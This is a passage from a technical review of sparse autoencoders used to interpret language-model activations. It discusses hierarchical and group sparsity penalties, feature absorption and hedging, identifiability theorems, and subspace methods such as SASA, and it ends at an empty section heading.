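A concept with cyclic values needs more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day that comes a given number of days after another. Dalili and Mahdavi changed the predicted day or month by moving activations around the circles in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They also found a curve for age, along which the model's preference shifts from "child" to "senior".

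Representing points on a circle, such as the days of the week, takes two signed coefficients, or at least three atoms if the coefficients can't be negative. With two perpendicular atoms of length one, the L1 penalty for a point on a circle of radius 1 varies from 1 to 1.41 depending on its angle, so it arbitrarily favours some days over others. The group lasso penalises the length of the coefficient pair, which is the same at every angle. This is a strong argument for grouping atoms into disjoint blocks, but not for arranging them in hierarchies.

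Whether language models represent weekdays on a circle is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts that leave the day uncertain, for example by saying that an event is usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. If the model represents weekdays by position on a ring, an uncertain day should lie on the arc between the two named days, but if each weekday has its own direction, it should lie on the straight line between them, inside the ring. In the second case, seven ordinary features, only one of which is normally active, might describe weekdays better than a two-dimensional group.

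### What the penalties assume

Under a hierarchical penalty, a code for a dog text uses both animal's atom and dog's. That makes sense if dog's atom holds only the difference r, because the two atoms then add up to the whole concept. If dog's atom already holds v + r, animal's atom is redundant. The geometry doesn't settle which atom a dictionary should contain, since either one, together with v, can build every activation that the other can. But the penalties differ. Suppose v and r both have length one and the activation is v + r:

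| Dictionary | L1 | Tree penalty, unit weights | Latent penalty, weights 1 and √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for animal and the difference | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Atoms for animal and the whole of dog | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

L1 favours the whole concept, while the tree penalty favours the difference. The latent penalty is the same for both because it depends only on the length of the pair, though a larger weight on the pair would favour the difference. Park and colleagues recommend difference atoms for SAEs because whole concepts such as animal, mammal and bird have similar directions and are hard to separate. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds an SAE on this idea.

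The assumption that a child concept implies its parent has partial support. In Park and colleagues' work, it is true by definition because the words for dogs are a subset of the words for animals. Sakata and colleagues read the parent from the activation at the child's token, which is closer to what the penalties require. But their test picks the best parent from a list, so it can't detect when no parent is present. They also kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Neither group tested ordinary text, where "dog" may be part of "hot dog" and the animal component may be weak or absent.

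Checking whether an SAE's animal feature fires whenever its dog feature does is a poor test of whether the model nests the two concepts. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal L1 dictionary with non-negative codes, no feature fires only while another is active. If dog fired only alongside animal, dog would be zero whenever animal was, and Dorrell's condition for an optimum would hold only if the two atoms were identical. Such a dictionary will therefore sometimes activate dog without animal, even if the model's activations for dogs always contain the animal direction. The proof doesn't cover TopK or other sparsity constraints.

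None of these studies tested concepts with several parents. WordNet contains such concepts, but Park and colleagues used one parent per child, Nava and Wyart cut the graph down to a tree and dropped ambiguous words, and Sakata and colleagues' data have one parent per node. If dog is a child of both animal and pet, the theory predicts that the difference between dog's vector and each parent's vector is perpendicular to that parent's vector. If animal and pet can vary independently, their vectors are also perpendicular to each other, so dog's vector must contain both in full. That would favour a graph over a tree, and it would be easy to check with the existing method.

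It is also an open question whether sibling concepts exclude each other inside the network. They do at the output, because the next token is a single word. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that exactly one child is active at a time, and Muchane and colleagues' SAE allows at most one child per active parent. But an activation midway through a text comparing dogs with wolves could plausibly contain both concepts. The overlapping and latent penalties allow this because neither can make siblings exclusive.

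## What happens when the dictionary is learned too

With a fixed dictionary, the penalty can only affect which code is chosen. An SAE learns its atoms along with the codes, so training can also lower the penalty by changing what the atoms represent. Hierarchies are especially vulnerable to this because a child concept always occurs with its parent, so a single atom can represent both.

### The price of a merged atom

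The dog text from earlier has activation v + r, where v is animal's direction and r is dog's perpendicular difference, both of length one. The faithful dictionary contains v and r, and the merged one contains v and (v + r)/√2. Both reconstruct the activations of texts about dogs and texts about animals in general without error, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

The tree penalty favors the faithful code only while the merged atom is at dog's node, below animal. But a learned atom can end up at any free node, including a root with nothing above it.

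| Penalty on the dog text | Atoms v and r | Merged atom in dog's place | Merged atom at its own root |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Tree penalty, unit weights | 2.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Latent penalty, weights 1 and √2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Number of active tree groups | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The tree penalty counts the merged atom's coefficient twice if the atom sits below animal (once in dog's own group and once in animal's), but only once if the atom is a root. A text about animals in general has a penalty of 1 either way, so moving the merged atom to its own root has no drawback.

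The same holds for any activation. With atoms of length one, the L1 penalty of an exact code is never less than the length of the activation, because arrows laid end to end are never shorter than the straight line. The unit-weight tree penalty is never less than L1, since each coefficient has its own group, whose norm is at least the coefficient's absolute value. A single root atom that points along the activation reaches this minimum. With enough free roots, a flat list of whole activations therefore minimizes the tree penalty, just as it minimizes L1. Dorrell describes this limit for L1, where widening the dictionary keeps splitting concepts until every direction in the data has its own atom.

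Limiting the number of roots does not always help. Suppose the tree has one root and one node below it. The merged atom could be at the root, with v at the lower node. The penalty would then be 1.41 instead of 2.41 for dog texts, and 2 instead of 1 for general animal texts, so the inverted tree has a lower total penalty whenever more than half of the animal texts are about dogs.

So far, animal and dog have had equal strength in every text. Suppose instead that their strengths, a for animal and c for dog, vary independently between 1 and 2. The atoms v and (v + 2r)/√5 can still code every dog text exactly without negative coefficients. The L1 penalty is about a + 0.62c for this code and a + c for the faithful one, so it still favours a mixed atom. The animal feature now activates at a − c/2 instead of a, so it is weaker but usually still active. Counting non-zeros doesn't favour either code,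 because both normally use two atoms. Merging can still lower a TopK SAE's overall error if the SAE codes the dog text with one atom, leaving a small error, and uses the spare non-zero elsewhere.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave absorption its name and showed how it arises.

The first demonstration used artificial data with four perpendicular feature directions in 50 dimensions. When the four features fired independently, an L1 SAE with four atoms recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the child's atom became the sum of both directions. The parent's atom was still correct, so checking that atom alone would not reveal that the encoder activated it only when the child was absent.

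Chanin and colleagues' main example from a language model concerns spelling. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The atom for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributes roughly as much of that direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature did. This effect disappeared after they removed the classifier's direction from the atom, which shows that the "short" feature was carrying the information about the first letter.

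To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the classifier gets right even though no feature for the letter fires. They counted a token as absorption when one other feature, aligned with the classifier, affected the model's answer much more than any other feature did. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the parent feature fires weakly, as in the example with varying strengths.

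First letters make a good test because the right answer is known, but "short" is not a kind of "starts with S" the way a dog is a kind of animal. The argument about the penalty applies to both cases because it depends only on which features fire together. Chanin and colleagues suggest the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as remedies. Judging by the table above, these would work only if no other placement of the merged atoms has a lower penalty.

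Dorrell also checked an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 Small against the condition that rules out nested features in an optimal L1 dictionary. None of 14 million pairs of features violated it. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French text or code, and they tended to be hierarchical.

### Hedging

Absorption needs a dictionary with room for both parent and child. If there is room for only one, a different error appears, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The atom for one concept then includes part of the direction of a correlated concept that has no atom of its own.

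Suppose the dictionary has a single atom, and one animal text in five is about a dog. If the atom is v, the error on every dog text is r. Tilting the atom slightly towards r reduces that error a lot and adds only a little error on the other texts. If the encoder uses the same direction as the atom and there are no biases, the direction that minimises the squared error is proportional to v + 0.24r. Chanin and colleagues ran a simulation with these frequencies and found that the trained atom contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's.

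Raising the L1 penalty did not remove the tilt. Dog never occurs without animal, so an atom tilted towards r fires no more often than v would. A stronger penalty did help when the two features were merely correlated, because the tilted atom then also fired on texts that contained only the second concept. When the features tended not to occur together, the atom included a negative amount of the other feature.

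Dorrell proves a related result for L1 dictionaries. If dog fires only when animal does and has no atom of its own, an optimal atom for animal must include some of dog's direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

The two errors respond to width in opposite ways. Wider SAEs absorb more, because they have more specific features that can take over a parent's direction, and narrower SAEs hedge more, because they leave more concepts without an atom. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. They then checked how far the old atoms had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. In one case they added a single feature, which came to track links to style sheets in web pages. The old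 atom that changed most in its direction belonged to a feature for link attributes in general. (Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild activations alone, reduce absorption but hedge more.)

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, so a structured penalty does not address it directly. If a tree contains animal and dog but has no atom for wolf, animal's atom will still tilt towards wolf. This tilt also makes checks of the geometry unreliable. In the example with one atom, the learned atom for animal has a cosine of 0.23 with r, although animal's true direction is perpendicular to r.

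### When one atom replaces a family

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" to mean that a single parent atom replaces the atoms of all its children, which is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. *HiPACE* derives the penalty at which this replacement becomes worthwhile.

In their artificial data, a parent has K possible children, each active independently with the same probability. An active child i contributes v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is a perpendicular unit vector, and α sets how much the child differs from the parent. With k active children, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ.

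Zhang and colleagues charge λ for every non-zero coefficient and add the squared error. They then compare two dictionaries. With one atom per child, the code is exact and costs λk. With v alone, the code needs one coefficient but misses all the differences, so it costs λ + α²k. The costs are equal at

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this value, the single parent atom gives a lower objective value. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as more children are active. A text that lists many animals is therefore easier to reduce to "animal" than a text that names two.

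The formula divides by zero when only one child is active. Both codes then use one coefficient, but only the parent atom leaves an error, so the child's atom gives a lower loss at every λ. The threshold therefore doesn't help with a text that mentions only a dog, where absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, is easiest to see.

The threshold also comes from comparing only two extremes, and neither is the faithful dictionary. The children's atoms contain the parent's direction, so they are merged atoms. A code with separate atoms for v and the differences would need k + 1 coefficients, and its loss would always be λ higher than that of the code with merged atoms. In a separate calculation, Zhang and colleagues consider codes that use the parent and only some of the active differences, and none of these has a lower loss than both extremes at the same λ.

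This result depends on every active child adding another copy of the parent, which is an unusual feature of the data. A text about a dog and a wolf, for example, has animal at strength 2. Suppose instead that animal stays at 1 and α is 1, so the activation is v + r₁ + r₂. Two merged atoms then leave a squared error of at least 1/3. The faithful code has no error but uses one more coefficient, so it has a lower loss whenever λ is below 1/3. If language models represent the parent only once, texts that mention several siblings may therefore help an SAE keep a separate atom for the parent.

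Zhang and colleagues report that their formula predicts the transition to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings, which have different values of K and α. However, this check computes the losses of the same two codes on random samples without any training, so it confirms only the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 settings, the SAEs switched within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12. In the other four, which all had 16 possible children, the SAEs kept a parent atom along with atoms for the differences.

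They also tested Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's atoms matched the family's shared direction than its members' directions. The theory predicts that this gap shrinks as the threshold rises. After adjusting for family size, the correlation between the gap and the threshold was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. On new families it was −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce this correlation.

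This supports the formula less than the correlations suggest. Zhang and colleagues used family size in place of the number of active children. Once they hold family size constant, the predicted threshold depends only on α², which they estimate from the spread of the family's activations. The correlation could mean only that tightly clustered families lie closer to a shared atom.

Zhang and colleagues also developed these measures after their preregistered test failed. That test measured how often a family's members shared the same strongest feature. Passing required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute the positive sign mainly to family size, but a version of the test on the larger Pythia-410m also failed. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations changed its output by the same amount as adding a child's direction, so the intervention does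 not show that the model uses a separate parent direction.

### Trained SAEs and optimal dictionaries

Training may not find the dictionary with the lowest loss in these comparisons. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them.

The data contain 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child can be active only when its parent is, and the experiment varies the share of pairs that are nested. Each feature is active in one in 32 samples, except for nested children, which are active in one in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 standard L1 SAEs, using 20 random starting points in each of ten settings. An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if every true direction had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. It counted as merging if any atom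 was close to a mixture of two true directions and not too close to either one alone.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none merged any features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an average error of roughly 0.1% of the signal or less. But the median cosine between a true direction and its closest atom was typically only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. At the strongest penalty, nearly half of all features fired on an average sample, compared with about 3% or less in the true code.

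Longer training did not help. In the setting where atoms matched the true directions best, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then did 3,300 more runs across all 165 planned settings, with the small random batches normally used for SAEs. These runs also produced no recoveries or merges, although a third of the SAEs had only 128 atoms and could not have recovered 256 directions.

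Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference. But nesting a pair also makes its child much rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity. Doubling the dictionary to 512 atoms helped more, raising the share of matched directions from 0.1% to 3.6% in the one setting where Plascencia compared the two sizes under the original training procedure.

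Theory predicts a different result. Plascencia cites a proof from MAIS, a research agenda by Lionel Levine, for data with one parent and one child. It shows that the optimal dictionary has one atom for the parent and one merged atom if the code for each sample is the best possible one. The trained SAEs have a one-step encoder and many more features, they learn from a finite sample, and gradient descent may not reach the best solution. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

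Chanin and colleagues' artificial data had four perpendicular directions, and their SAE learned clean atoms that it then merged in a predictable way. In Plascencia's data, by contrast, the directions outnumber the dimensions four to one and about eight features can be active at once. Absorption may require an SAE that already comes close to the true directions. If the SAE doesn't, a tree penalty has little to organise, though nobody has yet tried one on Plascencia's data.

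The failure may also be specific to L1, since TopK recovered almost every direction in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where the features were equally common. Running TopK on Plascencia's nested data would be an easy way to check.

### What identifiability theorems assume

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine its atoms, apart from their order and scale. Nesting can prevent this, as the example with v and r shows. If animal and dog always have equal strength, the data contain only v and v + r, and both dictionaries fit them perfectly with non-negative codes. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two dictionaries.

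Theorems avoid this ambiguity by restricting which features fire together. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove identifiability under four main conditions:

- Each activation contains only a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
- The true directions are nearly perpendicular.
- For any two features, the share of the first one's firings on which the second also fires is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

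The last quantity, activation coverage, would have to be far below 0.4% with 65,536 features, but a nested child has a coverage of 100% by definition. Rewriting the data with a merged atom removes the overlap but gives two atoms with a cosine of 0.71, which violates the condition on directions. In simulations with 256 features, Chen and colleagues found that their own training method recovered far fewer features once coverage came close to 1/√n, or about 6%. So the coverage condition matters for training as well as for the proof, at least for that method.

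*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all features are independent, which excludes nesting. It proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. The features for "dog" and "animal" would then almost never be active together, even in a text about a dog.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aim only for two training runs on the same distribution to arrive at nearly the same atoms and codes, not for either to recover the true dictionary. Their theorem assumes low reconstruction error, varied coefficients, and atoms that are close enough to perpendicular within the combinations that occur. It also assumes that, for every feature, two random activations can have that feature in common and no other. The feature "dog" violates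 this last assumption because any two activations that share it also share "animal".

The merged dictionary can pass it, since its animal and dog features don't have to fire together. So two runs could agree closely on a dictionary that has absorbed the hierarchy. Stability is necessary for finding the true concepts, as Nelson and colleagues point out, but it doesn't show that an SAE has found them.

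None of these theorems covers nested supports or structured penalties. Dalili and Mahdavi's theory does include groups of atoms, but the groups are disjoint and so can't express nesting. Dorrell's result for L1 comes closest to the nested case, and it is negative. A positive theorem would have to show that some structured penalty is lower for the faithful dictionary than for every merged one, wherever the merged atoms are in the tree.

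In practice, even stable atoms don't guarantee stable supports. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with several random seeds. Matched atoms from each pair of runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but on a given token, only about 40% of the features active in either run were active in both. Allowing negative coefficients raised this to 63%. A concept hierarchy is a rule about supports, so a hierarchy inferred from a single run may partly reflect the random seed.

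## Group sparsity applied to model activations

Several methods train SAEs whose features switch on and off in groups, without parent-child rules. Depending on the method, a group represents a level of generality, a subspace that holds one concept, or a set of inputs that should share a code. Most of this work concerns subspaces and aims to stop SAEs from spreading a single concept across many atoms.

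### How one concept comes to need many atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi consider a concept whose activations fill a sphere, or a patch of one, inside a d-dimensional subspace. Weekdays on a circle would be the case d = 2. Suppose an SAE can use at most k atoms at a time for this concept. If k is at least d, then d perpendicular atoms rebuild every point exactly. If k is smaller, each set of k atoms reaches only a k-dimensional slice of the subspace, so the SAE needs many slices to get close to every point. For points of length t and a largest permitted error ε, the number of atoms is at least

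C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. On a circle of radius 1, with one atom active at a time, an error of at most 0.1 takes 16 atoms and an error of at most 0.01 takes 158. If two atoms can be active together, two are enough.

The bound applies only when the SAE uses fewer non-zeros for a concept than the concept has dimensions. A TopK SAE with 120 non-zeros shares them across the whole activation, so it can use two of them for weekdays. The problem should therefore appear first in concepts with many dimensions, and on artificial data it did. For 16-dimensional concepts, cutting the number of non-zeros from 64 to 32 raised the number of atoms that account for 90% of a concept's reconstruction from 32 to 647. For four-dimensional concepts, the number of atoms stayed near eight.

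An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when the budget is generous, for the same reason that it merges animal with dog. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a concept that is spread evenly over the sphere and represented by d perpendicular atoms. They prove that adding an atom in any new direction within the concept's subspace lowers the expected loss, as long as λ is below t/√d. Their proof does not cover TopK.

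### Selecting whole subspaces

Their alternative, SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder), gives each group r atoms and processes an activation x in three steps:

1. For each group g, the encoder multiplies x by a small matrix E_g, which gives r scores.
2. It computes the length of each group's scores, keeps the s longest groups and sets the others to zero. Scores in a kept group pass through unchanged, including negative ones.
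3. The decoder multiplies each kept group's scores by that group's block of atoms, D_g, and adds up the results.

This is TopK applied to groups. It limits how many groups are active and has no preference among the codes within an active group, so it avoids the shrinkage of the group lasso. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖_*

where x̂ is the reconstruction. (A further term revives coordinates that have stopped firing.) The matrix D_g E_g turns an activation into the group's contribution, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Just as L1 sets some coefficients to zero, the nuclear norm removes some directions from the group, so a group of six atoms can end up using two dimensions. In practice the adjustment is incomplete. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional concepts from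 7.1 to 4.2, while groups matched to eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA recovers a concept in a very simple setting. Each activation contains only that concept, without noise, and the activations are spread evenly over the whole sphere. The proof also assumes that SASA selects one group at a time, each group has at least d atoms, and λ lies between 0 and t²/d. Every solution that minimizes the expected loss then sends almost all activations to the same group, which spans exactly the concept's subspace.

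The nuclear norm makes a single group optimal. Two groups could split the sphere between them and reconstruct it equally well, but each part of the sphere varies in all d directions, so both groups would need all d dimensions and the penalty would count them twice. For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.19 with one group and 0.33 with two groups that each handle two opposite quarters of the circle.

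The theorem does not cover activations that contain several concepts, or show that gradient descent finds the best solution. The seven weekdays are also far from evenly spread over a circle. The theorem does show that in the simplest case, the objective, unlike L1, does not reward splitting a concept.

An older result, from *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021), covers several active groups. For an encoder that applies group soft-thresholding once, they prove that a suitable threshold finds the right groups and that gradient descent then brings the dictionary into a neighbourhood of the true one. However, the proof requires training to start close to the true dictionary, and the number of active groups can't exceed the logarithm of the activation's width. That limit is 6.6 for GPT-2 Small, while SASA uses 20 groups. The proof also assumes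 that any two groups are active together about as rarely as independent groups would be, which excludes a child that always occurs with its parent.

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning one subspace takes less data than learning many split atoms. Their bounds support this only for concepts with more than about three dimensions. For a circle in 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 530,000 activations as sufficient to estimate the subspace, while the minimum for seeing each of 16 split atoms at least once is 86. The subspace requirement grows with (t/ε)² and the split-atom requirement roughly with (t/ε)^(d−1), so the comparison shifts in favour of subspaces as the concept's dimension d rises.

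### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Every dictionary had 24,576 atoms and a target of 120 non-zeros per token. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
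| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale from 0% for an activation of all zeros to 100% for the original. SASA loses 1.3%, three to four times the 0.3–0.4% that the SAEs lose. Its groups are also harder to describe in words, perhaps because one group covers several related meanings.

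The concept families are ten sets of words, such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. When scoring absorption on these families, Dalili and Mahdavi treated a whole SASA group as one unit but each SAE feature as its own unit. This favours SASA, because a six-dimensional group can hold more of a family than a single feature can. The first-letter test avoids the problem by scoring single coordinates for every method.

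When SASA used two atoms per group instead of six, its mean absorption in concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly as high as for the best SAE. Its mean absorption of first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, still well below BatchTopK's 25.3%. Wide groups therefore explain most of the improvement on families but little of the improvement on first letters. Some of the improvement on first letters could come from other differences in training, since SASA used normalised activations and a warm-up period and the SAEs did not.

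In the member test, a classifier predicts which member of a family a text mentions, such as which weekday, using only one SASA group or up to six SAE features. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the units that best detect the family as a whole. A feature that fires only on Tuesday is a poor detector of weekdays in general, so this choice tends to leave out the SAE features most useful for telling the members apart.

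For layer 8 of Mistral-7B, SASA used 4,096 groups of eight atoms, with ten groups active. Its mean absorption of first letters was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published SAE that other researchers trained under different conditions. Among the units selected for responding to month names, two SASA groups made up 67% of the total strength, while the twelve most important SAE features made up 28%.

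Intervening on such a group changes what Mistral-7B predicts. Removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. The remaining 41% suggests that some information about months lies outside the group. In prompts where a month name was unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised its probability from 6% to 79%.

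### Subspaces in vision models

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed the same idea for vision models under the name block-sparse featurizers. They derive it from a spike-and-slab prior, in which each group is either exactly zero or takes a random value within a ball. With Gaussian noise and a known dictionary whose atoms are perpendicular within each group, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active group. Unlike the lasso penalty, this one follows from a prior that produces exact zeros.

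They built three versions. The "vanilla" version has a free encoder and keeps the k longest groups. The "Grassmannian" version selects groups the same way but requires perpendicular atoms within each group and uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version applies group soft-thresholding and adds the sum of group lengths to the loss. None uses a ReLU, because non-negative coefficients would confine each group to a wedge of its subspace.

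On artificial sums of circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best-matching group explained on average 93–97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. For DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues had no true concepts to compare with, and reconstruction always improves with larger groups, so they counted the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. Groups save bits because only the active groups have to be identified. With the sizes from the GPT-2 experiment, identifying 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 179 bits, compared with about 1,089 for identifying 120 of 24,576 separate atoms.

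The shortest descriptions used groups of two to four atoms. Even groups of 16 atoms used only about three dimensions on average. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) suggests that this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. If so, there is little reason to expect the same number in language models.

Some groups in DINOv3 match physical quantities. When Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun, the length of one group's code followed the amount of light reaching the object, regardless of which object it was. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the rendering software provides the true amount of light for comparison.

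In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that groups still split concepts. They generated data from 128 concepts, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes, with four active at a time. On average, a Grassmannian featurizer with 256 groups of three atoms explained 77% of the variance of a concept's contribution, compared with 36% for a plain SAE and 65% for an SAE whose atoms they grouped after training. But in each of ten runs, some concepts needed two groups. Every concept fitted into a single group in at least one run, so which ones split seems to depend on chance in training. Reducing the number of groups to 128 didn't help, and allowing eight active groups instead of four split every concept.

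The two groups usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of the concept. SASA's nuclear norm would not obviously prevent this split, because the two groups together use no more dimensions than a single group covering the whole concept. The recovery theorem rules out the split only because it allows just one active group.

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the groups from longest to shortest and skips any group whose subspace overlaps noticeably with one already accepted. If two groups come to overlap strongly, the rule permanently excludes the one that has won less often whenever both compete. On data with correlated concepts, this raised the share of well-recovered concepts from 77% to 90%.

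They also tried mixing groups of one, two and three atoms in the same dictionary, but every attempt failed. Selecting groups by length favoured the largest ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the group's size, the usual correction in the group lasso, favoured single atoms. Concepts settled into groups of the wrong size early in training and could not move to the right ones without temporarily raising the loss. These failures matter for hierarchies because ancestor groups necessarily differ in size.

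### Groups as levels of generality

A group can also collect many unrelated concepts that are equally general. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren divide the code into five fixed groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next. Their method, EWG-SAE, is meant to stop specific features from absorbing general ones. They cite negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy, but a child feature that fires only with its parent should correlate positively with it.

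The dog text with activation v + r shows when unequal penalties could prevent absorption. Suppose the dog group has a penalty weight of 1, the animal group has a smaller weight w, and no other features in these groups are active. The faithful code has a penalty of w + 1, which is lower than the 1.41 for a merged atom in the dog group if w is below 0.41. This requires animal to be at least two groups further along. But a merged atom in the animal group has a penalty of only 1.41w, which is always less than w + 1. Unequal penalties can therefore prevent absorption only if something keeps specific concepts out of the lightly penalised groups. EWG-SAE also does not link a particular child to its parent, so a dog feature can fire without animal.

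*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "structured SAE" that writes the code as a sum S + R, with a sparsity penalty on S and a nuclear norm penalty on R. It doesn't use groups. The nuclear norm encourages R to be low-rank, so that the codes of many inputs mix a few shared patterns, which is one way to model concepts that depend on each other. On three sizes of Pythia, its features correlated better with 27 binary concepts than those of three other SAEs, though all the average correlations were below 0.8. Since nothing forces R to be sparse, the sum can have few zeros even when S has many, so the method is poorly suited to recovering a hierarchy from supports.

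### Groups of inputs

In the remaining methods, a group contains the same feature's coefficients on several inputs. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, use this for CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to an image and its caption. Ordinary SAEs trained on these vectors tend to learn separate features for images and text. Kaushik and colleagues add the penalty

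Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where z is the image's code and w the caption's. If the image activates one dog feature and the caption another, both with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they share a feature, it is 1.41. Training also hides the same random set of features from both inputs, which forces them to choose from the same remainder.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the codes by matching images to the names of their classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 66% with a TopK SAE to 81% with the group penalty and 84% when random hiding was added. The original CLIP vectors reached 92%. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, far below the 69% reached by the original vectors. They also prove that a dictionary with separate image and text features can always be turned into one with shared features, but the proof adds one atom for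 every image-caption pair, so it has little bearing on dictionaries of a practical size.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, apply group sparsity inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also takes images. They cluster the patches of each image into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. For each feature and region, they form a vector that records whether the feature is on (1) or off (0) at each patch, and they penalise the sum of these vectors' lengths. One feature that fires on four patches in a region adds 2 to the penalty, while four features that fire on one patch each add 4 in total. The penalty therefore favours using the same few features throughout a region.

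Liao and colleagues use the shared supports only during training. Their encoder still decodes each patch separately, so it does not get the reduction in measurements that Baraniuk and colleagues found for signals with a common support. In layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.52 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Explained variance stayed above 99%. The regions in this test come from the same clustering method as the regions in the penalty, so the penalty should produce some improvement even if the regions do not match real concepts.

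A second penalty in their method works against general concepts because it discourages a feature from firing in several regions. For each feature, it adds up the lengths across regions and squares the total. In a picture with a dog in one region and a wolf in another, each a single patch, separate features for animal, dog and wolf give a penalty of 2² + 1 + 1 = 6, while merged features for the whole dog and the whole wolf give 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore favors absorption whenever sibling concepts appear in different regions of the same picture.

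### Why disjoint groups miss nesting

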